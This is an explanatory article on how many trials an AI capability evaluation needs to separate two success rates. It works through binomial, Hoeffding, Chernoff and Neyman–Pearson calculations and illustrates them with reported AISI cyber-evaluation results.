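# Testing AI capability claims: how many trials separate a capable system from an incapable one

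## A capability claim as a choice between two success rates

An AI capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do a certain kind of task, such as fixing software, answering exam questions or breaking into a computer network. An evaluator gives the system a number of tasks, marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and draws a conclusion from the count. AI companies use these conclusions when deciding whether to release a model, and governments use them when deciding whether to restrict one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequences of a mistake in each direction. If the evaluator overlooks a dangerous capability, the resulting decision may carry serious risks. If the evaluator is too strict, developers may needlessly hold back a useful system, and people may stop trusting the evaluation.

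A system that solves 3 tasks out of 10 could have a long-run success rate of 40% or 20%, because either rate will quite often produce that score. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that benchmark scores are inferences about capability, although people usually present them as direct measurements. To make the inference, the evaluator has to name one success rate that would count as capable and another that would count as incapable, and then work out how often ten attempts would lead to the wrong conclusion.

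### Trials and the binomial distribution

A trial is one attempt by the system, which the evaluator scores as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A configuration is the model plus its prompt, tools, sampling settings (which control how randomly it picks words) and any other choices the evaluator fixes for the test. The success rate, p, is the probability that a configuration succeeds in one trial on a task drawn from a stated set. The evaluator can't observe p directly, only the number of successes, k, in n trials.

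The binomial distribution connects the two. It applies when every trial has the same probability of success and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances on another. The formula, which the University of Saskatchewan's *Probability and the Binomial Distributions* derives, is

P(k successes in n trials) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k successes can occur in n trials. For three successes in ten trials, there are 120 orders. If p is 0.2, each order has probability 0.2³ × 0.8⁷, or about 0.0017, so the chance of exactly three successes is 0.201. If p is 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.215.

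Ten tasks drawn at random from a large pool, with one attempt at each, fit this model well. The tasks may differ in difficulty, but each random draw from the pool has the same overall chance of success. Ten attempts at a single task can also fit, though p is then the success rate on that task. Five attempts at each of two tasks do not fit if p is meant to be the success rate across the whole pool, because the five attempts at an easy task will tend to succeed together.

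### Two rates and two errors

The evaluator must use the test to choose between two success rates, the incapable rate, p0, and the higher capable rate, p1. The gap, Δ, is p1 minus p0. The evaluator can make a false alarm, which is calling an incapable configuration capable and has probability α, or a miss, which is calling a capable configuration incapable and has probability β.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this way of testing in papers from 1928 to 1934. According to Amstat News, they called rejecting a true hypothesis an error of the first kind and accepting a false one an error of the second kind, which is why textbooks call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error. The labels depend on the starting hypothesis. In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US military testers, Truett (2013) shows that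 α is the risk of failing a good product in factory inspection but the risk of passing a bad one in traditional military testing. Here the starting hypothesis is always that the configuration is incapable.

Take p0 = 0.2 and p1 = 0.4, so that the gap is also 0.2, and suppose that the evaluator will tolerate a 5% chance of each error. On a multiple-choice test with five options, 0.2 is the rate of blind guessing. With ten trials an obvious rule is to call the configuration capable if it succeeds at least three times, since three in ten lies halfway between the two rates. Adding up entries in the University of West Florida's *Binomial Probability Distribution Table* gives the error rates for this cut-off and its neighbours:

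| Successes in 10 needed for a verdict of "capable" | False alarms, if p = 0.2 | Misses, if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 62.4% | 4.6% |
| 3 or more | 32.2% | 16.7% |
| 4 or more | 12.1% | 38.2% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 63.3% |

A cut-off of three therefore passes almost a third of incapable configurations and fails a sixth of capable ones. Moving the cut-off reduces one error rate but raises the other, and no row comes close to 5% in both columns. Ten trials are too few for this question whatever rule the evaluator adopts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points.

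A result of three successes is even less informative than it appears from the table. Its probability is 0.215 under the capable rate and 0.201 under the incapable rate. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.07. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the odds at about 52 to 48 in favor of the capable rate.

### Four different claims

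"The system is capable" can mean that its success rate is above some threshold or higher than another system's, or that it can do the task at all. Evaluators also make the opposite claim, that a rate is below a threshold. Three successes in ten trials can be ample evidence for one of these claims and nearly useless for the others.

A real case shows how. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. These were ten attempts at one task, so the relevant rate is the rate on that task. Luck does not carry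 an incapable system through 32 steps, which puts the incapable rate close to zero, and a single genuine success is enough to show that the model can do the task at all. AISI concluded that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access to them. (Ten failures would not have proved the opposite, since a system with a low success rate can easily fail ten times.)

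Showing that the rate is above a threshold takes more evidence. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of planning in language models, gives a standard test. Its models had to choose among k branches, so a model that guesses has a success rate of 1/k. The test calculates the binomial probability that guessing would produce at least the observed number of successes, and rejects guessing only if that probability is no more than α, the accepted false alarm rate. With five branches, the guessing rate is 0.2 and the probability of at least 3 successes in 10 trials is 32%, which is too high to rule out guessing. With α set at 5%, the model would need at least 5 successes in 10.

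To test the claim that the rate is below 0.4, the evaluator calculates how often a configuration with a rate of exactly 0.4 would get three or fewer successes in ten trials. This would happen 38% of the time, and only a result of 0 or 1 would support the claim at the 5% level. Three successes in ten trials are therefore not good evidence for either the claim that the rate is above 0.2 or the claim that it is below 0.4.

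Comparing two systems is harder still, because both rates are unknown. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests on the same simulated network, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Chance alone could produce this gap. If the two had the same success rate, and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, Mythos Preview would get six or more of them 18% of the time.

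*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between capabilities that are absent from a model, partially present and robustly present. These claims are easy to confuse. A few successes on a hard task show that a capability is at least partially present. "Robustly present" would have to mean a success rate above some fairly high threshold on a wide set of tasks, and 3 successes out of 10 on one task are no evidence of that.

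### What the success rate belongs to

A model's success rate on a task depends on the conditions of the test. When AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per task, it always succeeded on five of the six longest tasks in one set of cyber problems, but not on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the same model solved the sixth task on every attempt.

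*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluator should record to identify the system under test, including the model's name and version, whether it has had extra training, the settings, the tools, the token budget and how the evaluator accesses the model. Omitting the version alone can cause disagreement. In 2026, some people said Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, while others saw a large lead. The research group Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one close to GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations.

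More trials do not fix this problem. Jo and Wilson write the score on a question as a sum: the model's underlying ability on that question, plus shifts due to the wording, to settings such as sampling temperature, and to the surrounding context, plus random error. Repeating the trial under the same conditions averages away the random error but leaves the shifts in place. Ten thousand trials with a poor prompt therefore give a precise estimate only of the success rate with that prompt. Anwar and colleagues point out that an elaborate prompt full of explanations and examples may instead teach the model something it could not do before. Treating p as a property of the configuration avoids having to decide whether the prompt hid an ability or taught one, but it also means that p is weaker evidence about the model than readers tend to assume. Readers at least need to know the configuration. *Frontier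 Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, marks a paper as failing if it tested a model that can reason at length or use tools and did not report whether those features were on.

A success rate also depends on the set of tasks. The newer Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. *New Report*, from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. An evaluator can't learn from ten attempts at one task how much that task differs from others. AISI made a complete claim when it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80%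 of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's set.

### Rates in between, and the choice of the gap

A real system's success rate may not be exactly 0.2 or 0.4. With ten trials and a cut-off of three, the chance of a "capable" verdict is 7% if the true rate is 0.1, 32% at 0.2, 62% at 0.3, 83% at 0.4 and 95% at 0.5. Engineers call a plot of these chances an operating characteristic curve. Because the curve always rises, a limit on false alarms at p0 also holds for every lower rate, and a limit on misses at p1 also holds for every higher one. Neither limit applies between p0 and p1. More trials make the curve steeper, but a configuration whose true rate equals the cut-off as a share of trials will still pass about half the time. By choosing p0 and p1, the evaluator accepts either verdict for any rate between them.

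Truett explains why a single threshold, with every rate above it capable and every rate below it incapable, can't keep both risks low. If p0 and p1 are the same number, a configuration at that rate must either pass or fail, so the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to 1. Holding false alarms to 5% then means a 95% miss rate for a system that only just meets the standard, however many trials are run.

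Testers therefore have to choose a gap between the two success rates, and its size largely determines how many trials they need. Truett asks testers what level of performance they want to pass and what level they want to fail. In his example, a system should pass if it works 90% of the time and fail if it works 80% of the time, with a 10% risk of each error, and this takes 86 trials. Lowering the failing level to 75% cuts the number to 40, while raising it to 85% increases it to 288.

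Someone has to choose the two success rates, because statistics cannot supply them. Abraham Wald, who developed the theory of tests that stop early, left that choice to the investigator. According to the summary of Wald (1945) in *SEQUENTIAL METHOD OF SAMPLING FOR DECIDING BETWEEN 2 COURSES OF ACTION*, the investigator decides what risks of error are acceptable, and each risk goes with a chosen value of the quantity being tested. For dangerous capabilities, Gekker and colleagues suggest starting from the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, or from what attackers can already do without the system. They also want everyone to agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation, rather than argue about it once results are in.

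An evaluator who sees 3 successes in 10 trials, and only then decides that an incapable system would succeed 5% of the time, can report strong evidence of capability, since such a system would do this well only about 1% of the time. A colleague who decides that a capable system should succeed 70% of the time can report equally strong evidence against capability from the same trials. Choosing the gap beforehand prevents this, and also lets evaluators check whether the test is worth running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing a power analysis before any evaluation, which means calculating the chance that the test will detect a difference of the chosen size. It cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues, which found that many test sets in GLUE, a well-known collection of language tests, could not detect the small improvements that researchers were reporting on them.

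## How many trials Hoeffding's inequality asks for

Ten trials can't reliably separate a success rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4. More trials can, because the share of successes tends to get closer to the true success rate as the number of trials grows. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the probability that the share differs from the true rate by a given amount or more. An evaluator can use it to find a number of trials that is certain to be enough, and the calculation needs only a pocket calculator.

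### The inequality

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials, each with a result between 0 and 1, and let p be the average that the evaluator should expect in the long run. Then for any distance t above zero,

P(average ≥ p + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The same limit applies to P(average ≤ p − t).

If each success is scored 1 and each failure 0, the average is the share of successes and p is the success rate. With 150 trials and t = 0.1, the right-hand side is exp(−3), or about 5%. A configuration with a success rate of 0.2 therefore has at most a 5% chance of succeeding in 30% or more of 150 trials.

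### Why it holds

*A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) gives the full proof. Let S be the total of the n results, so that its expected value is np. For any positive number λ, exp(λ(S − np)) grows very quickly as S rises above np. S is at least np + nt exactly when this exponential is at least exp(λnt), so a bound on the probability of one event is also a bound on the other.

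Markov's inequality supplies such a limit. It applies to any quantity that is never negative, and its content is that the quantity can reach a value a with probability at most its mean divided by a. (If the average income in a town is $30,000, at most a tenth of the residents can earn $300,000.) Applied to the exponential, with E standing for the mean, this gives

P(S ≥ np + nt) ≤ E[exp(λ(S − np))] / exp(λnt)

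The mean on top is an exponential moment. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, one for each trial, and since the trials are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. It is therefore enough to find a limit for a single trial. Hoeffding's lemma provides one. For a result X between 0 and 1 with mean p,

E[exp(λ(X − p))] ≤ exp(λ²/8)

Lecture notes from Binghamton University, *Chapter 3 Concentration Inequalities*, prove the lemma by bounding the logarithm of the left-hand side as λ increases from zero. At λ = 0 the logarithm and its slope are both zero. The logarithm's second derivative is the variance of a reweighted version of X, which still lies between 0 and 1, so this variance is at most 1/4. Integrating that bound twice from zero shows that the logarithm is at most λ²/8.

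Multiplying the n single-trial limits together and dividing by exp(λnt) gives exp(nλ²/8 − λnt). This limit holds for every positive λ and is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). With 150 trials and t = 0.1, λ is 0.4. The exponential moment is at most exp(3), about 20, and exp(λnt) is exp(6), about 403, so their ratio is at most the 5% above. The same argument applied to failures instead of successes gives the limit for unusually low averages.

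### The midpoint test

An evaluator who has chosen an incapable rate p0 and a capable rate p1 can put the cut-off halfway between them and call the configuration capable if its share of successes is above the cut-off. An incapable configuration then causes a false alarm only if its share of successes exceeds p0 by at least half the gap. Putting t = Δ/2 into Hoeffding's inequality gives

false alarm rate ≤ exp(−2n(Δ/2)²) = exp(−nΔ²/2)

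A capable configuration has to fall short of p1 by at least half the gap to cause a miss, so the miss rate has the same limit. Let δ be the highest rate that the evaluator will accept for either error. Both errors stay within δ if exp(−nΔ²/2) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms turns this into nΔ²/2 ≥ ln(1/δ), and so

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²

For success rates of 0.2 and 0.4 and error rates of 5%, ln(1/0.05) is 2.996. Twice that, divided by the square of the 0.2 gap between the success rates, is 149.8, so the evaluator needs 150 trials. An incapable configuration should succeed about 30 times and a capable one about 60 times, and the cut-off is 45.

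da Silveira and Smid (2022), in *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin*, describe the same test for a coin that lands heads with one of two known probabilities. Their formula is ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), which looks different only because ε is the distance from the midpoint to either rate, or half the gap. If the number of heads falls exactly on the cut-off, their rule chooses the lower rate. The opposite rule would be equally safe, since Hoeffding's inequality already counts a tie as an error on both sides.

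The table gives the number of trials for various gaps, rounded up.

| Gap between the two success rates | Trials for errors of at most 5% | Trials for errors of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 231 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 922 |
| 0.05 | 2,397 | 3,685 |
| 0.02 | 14,979 | 23,026 |

These numbers are sufficient but not the smallest possible. For Truett's test of 80% against 90% with 10% error rates, the formula gives 461 trials, while his plan uses 86.

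An evaluator with a fixed budget can use the formula in reverse to find the smallest gap that a test is guaranteed to resolve, √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hoeffding's inequality when discussing the size of its tests, but cost also influenced the choice, because attacking an AI judge means generating text with two models and commercial models are expensive to run at scale. The study used 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, and 200 per model after pooling four tasks. In a midpoint test with a 5% error rate, 50 trials are enough for a gap of about 0.35 and 200 for a gap of about 0.17. The study gives 100 to 500 examples as the typical range in current work on language model safety, which corresponds to gaps from about 0.24 down to 0.11. All of these sizes are far too small for Hoeffding's inequality to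 guarantee that a test can resolve a gap of five percentage points.

Measuring a success rate takes somewhat more trials than choosing between two rates. The estimate can be too high or too low, and the limits on the probabilities of these two errors add up, so an evaluator who wants to be within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − δ needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) trials. Getting within 0.1 of the true rate with 95% confidence takes 185 trials, compared with 150 for deciding between 0.2 and 0.4. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives getting within 0.01 with 95% confidence as a common goal for evaluators. By this formula, that takes 18,445 trials, more than the number of questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

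### When one error is worse than the other

The two errors are rarely equally harmful. If the capability is dangerous, missing it may be much worse than raising a false alarm, and the evaluator will want β to be smaller than α. The cut-off should then be closer to the incapable system's success rate.

Put the cut-off at a distance t₀ above p0 and t₁ below p1, so that t₀ + t₁ = Δ. The false alarm rate is at most exp(−2nt₀²), and setting this equal to α gives t₀ = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). In the same way, t₁ = √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). The two distances have to add up to the gap, and solving for n gives

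n = (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² / (2Δ²)

The cut-off is at

p0 + Δ × √ln(1/α) / (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))

If α and β are equal, the cut-off is back at the midpoint and the formula for n reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose an evaluator distinguishing a success rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4 accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm but only a 1% chance of a miss. The formula gives 168 trials with a cut-off of 0.283, so a verdict of "capable" requires at least 48 successes. If the evaluator swaps the two error rates, the number of trials stays the same, but the cut-off rises to 0.317 and the verdict requires at least 54 successes. Holding both error rates to 1% would take 231 trials, 63 more than when one of them is 10%.

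### Small gaps cost more than small error rates

Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The standard deviation of the share of successes, which measures its typical distance from the success rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). The gap is squared because halving this standard deviation takes four times as many trials. Detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points instead of 20 takes a hundred times as many.

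The number of trials needed depends on the error rate only through its logarithm. Each further trial multiplies the upper bound on both error rates by exp(−Δ²/2). For a gap of 0.2, this factor is about 0.98, so the bound becomes ten times smaller with about every 115 trials. At that gap, reducing the error rates from 5% to 1% takes 81 more trials, and reaching one in a million takes only 691 trials in total. The 600 trials needed to hold each error rate to 5% for a gap of 0.1 would hold each to about six in a million for a gap of 0.2.

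This keeps the number of trials per capability fairly low even when an evaluator tests many capabilities at once. Suppose an evaluator tests twenty capabilities, each with a gap of 0.2, and wants at most a 5% chance of getting any of the twenty verdicts wrong. The chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so holding each to 0.25% is enough. That takes 300 trials per capability instead of 150.

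The many trials that small gaps require are harder to avoid. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, studied AI agents that had failed partway through a task and could retry, check their work or hand over to another agent. They used Hoeffding's inequality to certify which action was best. They certified an action only if its observed success rate exceeded every other action's by more than 2√(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)), where m is the number of actions, n is the number of runs of each and δ is the allowed error rate. With three actions and a 5% error rate, the required lead is 0.27 after 128 runs of each action and 0.14 after 512.

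When the true gap was 0.40, the rule certified the best action 97.9% of the time after 128 runs. When it was 0.06, the rule almost never certified a winner, even after 512 runs. Xu and colleagues report that gaps in this kind of experiment are usually 5 to 10 percentage points, and that certifying a winner with gaps that small would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action, far more than evaluators can currently afford.

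### Chernoff's sharper bound

Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest variance that a result between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4. Trials with a success rate of 0.2 have a variance of only 0.16, and trials with a rate of 0.01 have almost none. If every trial is a success or a failure, the evaluator doesn't need the lemma, because the exponential moment of a single trial is exactly 1 − p + p·exp(λ). Using this in the same argument, and again choosing the best λ, gives for any cut-off r above p

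P(share of successes ≥ r) ≤ exp(−n·D(r‖p))

D(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

D is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the success rates r and p. It is zero when r and p are equal and grows as they move apart. When the cut-off r is below p, the same expression is an upper bound on the probability that the share of successes is r or less.

The method comes from Chernoff (1952), *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis*, though Chernoff credited the bound itself to Herman Rubin. Chernoff wanted to compare tests by the number of observations each needs for the same error rates. He showed that the probability of an extreme total behaves roughly like mⁿ, where m is the smallest value of the exponential moment measured from the cut-off. For successes and failures, m is exp(−D), so the relative entropy D gives the true rate at which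 error probabilities fall when the cut-off is fixed and n is large. Gerbessiotis notes that the strongest of Hoeffding's theorems has the same form as Chernoff's bound for such trials, which is why people often use the two names for the same result.

One of the proofs that Mulzer (2018) collects in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* shows how relative entropy is related to the likelihood ratio. Any particular sequence of 150 trials with 45 successes, a share of 0.3, is 68 times as probable under a success rate of 0.3 as under a rate of 0.2, and the ratio is higher for sequences with more successes. The probabilities of all sequences with at least 45 successes add up to at most 1 under the rate of 0.3, so they add up to at most 1/68, or 1.5%, under the rate of 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 5% for the same event. The relative entropy of 0.028 is the natural logarithm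 of 68, divided by the 150 trials, so it measures the average evidence per trial when the share of successes is exactly 0.3.

Hoeffding's inequality follows from Chernoff's bound through Pinsker's inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives for two success rates as

D(r‖p) ≥ 2(r − p)²

This follows from treating the relative entropy as a function of r, with p fixed. The function and its slope are both zero at r = p, and its second derivative is 1/(r(1 − r)). Since r(1 − r) is at most 1/4, the second derivative is at least 4, and integrating twice shows that the relative entropy is at least 2(r − p)². Substituting this lower bound for D in Chernoff's bound, and writing t for r − p, gives exp(−2nt²).

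Chernoff's bound is therefore never weaker than Hoeffding's. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) adds that it is much tighter when the observed rate is close to zero. For rates of 0.2 and 0.4, it reduces the required number of trials only modestly. With the cut-off at 0.3, Chernoff's bound guarantees error rates of at most 5% after 139 trials. Moving the cut-off to 0.293, where the bounds on the two error rates are equal, reduces this to 122.

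With a gap of 0.1 the saving depends heavily on where the two rates lie. Separating 0.45 from 0.55 takes 597 trials by Chernoff's bound, hardly fewer than Hoeffding's 600. Separating 0.01 from 0.11 takes only 102. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities often use tasks on which an incapable system would almost never succeed, and for them Hoeffding's formula greatly overstates the work. (Hoeffding's own inequalities have improved too: according to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them in 1995.)

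### What the inequality assumes

The proof relies on the trials being independent when it replaces the mean of a product with the product of the means. If successes tend to occur together, for instance when many questions depend on the same fact, the effective number of trials is smaller than the actual number and the guarantee fails.

Chernoff's bound still holds for some kinds of dependent trials. Mulzer shows that it holds for draws without replacement, so an evaluator can pick 150 different questions from a bank of 500 and keep the guarantee for the average success rate across the bank. It also holds for results that are negatively correlated in a suitable sense, because a success in one trial then makes success in the others less likely, and the total varies less.

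Scores must also lie in a range known beforehand. Partial credit is allowed. Dividing a score from 0 to 10 by ten puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 and also divides the gap by ten. For a given gap in the original units, the number of trials grows with the square of the range. The range has to cover every possible score, not only the observed ones. If the score is the amount of money an agent earns, it has no such range unless the test limits earnings, and one enormous profit could dominate the average.

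The evaluator must fix the number of trials and the cut-off before seeing any results, because the proof treats n and t as constants. If the evaluator repeats the 150-trial test each time a configuration fails and accepts the first pass, the limit on false alarms rises from 5% for one run to 50% for ten. The simple test of da Silveira and Smid also requires knowing the gap in advance. When the gap is unknown, they test for a large one first and then for smaller ones, with a stricter error limit in each round so that the total risk stays within δ.

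Hoeffding's inequality allows each trial to have its own success rate, with p as their average, so a test can mix easy and hard questions. The evaluator doesn't need to know the variance of the scores or assume that they follow a bell curve. The limit is valid for any number of trials, but it may be too weak to be useful when there are few. With ten trials and a gap of 0.2, it guarantees only that each error rate is below 82%.

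## The fewest trials any test can need

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 150 trials can separate a success rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4 with error rates of at most 5%, but fewer may be enough. An evaluator has to know which test is best and how often it gives the wrong answer to find the minimum.

### The best test counts successes

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, found the best way to choose between two fully specified hypotheses. The evaluator divides the probability of the observed results under the capable rate by their probability under the incapable rate, and calls the configuration capable if this likelihood ratio is above a cut-off. No test with as few false alarms has fewer misses, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

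The proof compares test A, which has a cut-off of c on the likelihood ratio, with any other test B that has no more false alarms. The two differ only on results that count as "capable" in one test but not the other. Results that count only in A are at least c times as probable under the capable rate as under the incapable rate, and results that count only in B are at most c times as probable. Since B has no more false alarms than A, the results that count only in B have no more total probability under the incapable rate than those that count only in A. The same must then be true under the capable rate, so A detects a capable configuration at least as often as B.

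For trials that end in success or failure, the likelihood ratio after k successes in n trials is

(p1/p0)ᵏ × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With rates of 0.2 and 0.4, each success doubles the ratio and each failure multiplies it by 0.75. The order of the results makes no difference, and more successes always mean a higher ratio. A cut-off on the ratio is therefore the same as a cut-off on the number of successes, and an evaluator can't improve on it by looking at streaks or giving later trials more weight. For a given false alarm rate, the cut-off depends only on n and p0, so the same test is best against every success rate above p0. The evaluator needs p1 only to decide how many trials to run.

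Counting successes is best only if all trials have the same two rates. If the evaluator knows the rates for each task, some successes should count for more than others. A success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 20 on a task with rates of 0.01 and 0.2, but by only 1.4 on a task with rates of 0.5 and 0.7.

An evaluator can also lose evidence by reducing a detailed score to a pass or a fail. In *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025) showed that with the best possible pass mark, the number of trials grows by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number needed with the full scores.

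### Chernoff information and Hellinger divergence

Even the best test makes errors, because some results are fairly probable under both rates. Whichever rate the test picks for a given sequence of results, it will be wrong if the other rate is the true one. With a cut-off of 1 on the likelihood ratio, the test picks the rate under which the sequence is more probable, so each sequence adds only the smaller of its two probabilities to the total error. The false alarm rate plus the miss rate therefore equals the sum of these smaller probabilities over all possible sequences.

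That sum is awkward to calculate for large n, but there is a convenient upper limit. The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never more than aᵞb¹⁻ᵞ, for any weight γ between 0 and 1. For a single trial, this gives an overlap of

A(γ) = p0ᵞ p1¹⁻ᵞ + (1 − p0)ᵞ (1 − p1)¹⁻ᵞ

The trials are independent, so the overlap for n trials is A(γ)ⁿ. The Chernoff information, C, is the negative logarithm of the overlap at the weight that makes it smallest:

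C = −ln (smallest value of A(γ))

Therefore, α + β ≤ exp(−nC). The overlap at equal weights, A(½), is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, and its negative logarithm is the Bhattacharyya distance. In *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, Nielsen (2022) calls Chernoff information the "maximally skewed Bhattacharyya distance", because the evaluator may choose a weight other than one half.

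The Hellinger divergence is simpler still. It is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities:

H² = ½(√p1 − √p0)² + ½(√(1 − p1) − √(1 − p0))² = 1 − A(½)

Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* that the Chernoff information is at least as large as the Bhattacharyya distance, which is at least as large as the Hellinger divergence. For rates of 0.2 and 0.4 the three are almost equal, at 0.02467, 0.02464 and 0.02434.

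Chernoff information is also a relative entropy. At one particular share of successes, r, the relative entropies D(r‖p0) and D(r‖p1) are equal, and both equal C. This share is

r = ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1)) / ln(p1(1 − p0)/(p0(1 − p1)))

and for 0.2 and 0.4 it is 0.293, the cut-off that balanced Chernoff's two bounds. It is also the share at which the likelihood ratio equals 1. A higher cut-off would make misses fall more slowly as n grows, and a lower one would do the same to false alarms. No test can therefore make both error rates fall faster than exp(−nC) in the long run.

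The same overlap gives a lower limit on the number of trials. A verdict is a summary of the results, and summarising can only increase the overlap between two hypotheses. The overlap of the verdicts must therefore be at least A(½)ⁿ:

√(α(1 − β)) + √((1 − α)β) ≥ A(½)ⁿ

Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026) list this among several such limits in *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences*. With both error rates at 5%, the left-hand side is 0.436. In the running example, A(½) is 0.9757, and it must be raised to the 34th power to fall below 0.436, so no test can achieve these error rates with only 33 trials.

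### 150, 122 or 54 trials

Setting exp(−nC) equal to 5% gives 122 trials, the same number as Chernoff's bound with the balanced cut-off. Hoeffding's bound gives 150 because it allows for the largest possible variance instead of using the actual success rates.

Most textbooks would give a much smaller number. They treat the number of successes as following a bell curve, on which 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The cut-off must be at least that far above the incapable configuration's expected score and at least that far below the capable one's. Both are possible when

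n ≥ (1.645 × (√(p0(1 − p0)) + √(p1(1 − p1))) / Δ)²

which comes to 54 trials.

The difference between 122 and 54 arises because an exponential bound overstates the area in the tail of the bell curve. At z standard deviations from the mean, the bound is exp(−z²/2), which falls to 5% at z = 2.448. The number of trials grows with the square of this distance, so the bound requires about 2.2 times as many as the bell curve does. The factor falls to 1.7 for error rates of 1% and 1.2 for one in a million.

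*Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024) measures the same effect with 50 trials and rates of 0.25 and 0.6. If the miss rate may be at most 0.34%, the best test has a false alarm rate of 0.6%. The exponential rate alone predicts 21%. Adding a correction that depends on the logarithm of n, the number of trials, lowers the prediction to 1.0%. When both error rates fall together, the correction divides each of them by a factor that grows like the square root of n.

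The bell curve is an approximation, so the evaluator should check its answer by adding up exact binomial probabilities. With 54 trials and a cut-off of 16 successes, the false alarm rate is 6.0% and the miss rate is 4.3%. With a cut-off of 17, the rates are 3.1% and 7.7%. The bell curve puts the ideal boundary at about 15.65 successes, but the cut-off has to be a whole number. The smallest number of trials that works is 60, with a cut-off of 18, a false alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 4.1%. Three smaller numbers narrowly fail, 56 and 59 because the miss rate is too high and 57 because the false alarm rate is too high.

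The Neyman–Pearson lemma also covers tests that settle borderline scores at random. With 56 trials, an evaluator could keep both error rates within 5% by passing every configuration with 17 or more successes and randomly passing about 19% of those with exactly 16. Few evaluators would want to decide at random whether a system is capable, so the practical minimum is 60 trials.

| Calculation for rates of 0.2 and 0.4, with errors of at most 5% | Trials |
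|---|---|
| Lower limit from the Hellinger divergence | 34 |
| Bell curve | 54 |
| Exact minimum, settling borderline scores at random | 56 |
| Exact minimum with an ordinary cut-off | 60 |
| Upper limit from Bruno and colleagues | 94 |
| Chernoff information | 122 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 150 |

The limit of 94 is lower than 122 because exp(−nC) is an upper bound on the sum of the two error rates, so when the rates are equal, each is at most half of exp(−nC).

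An evaluator planning a test can use the bell curve to estimate the number of trials, then increase that number slightly in a spreadsheet until the exact error rates are low enough. The cruder formulas are still useful for showing how the number of trials depends on the two success rates, and for proofs that must hold in every case.

### The same gap is cheaper near zero

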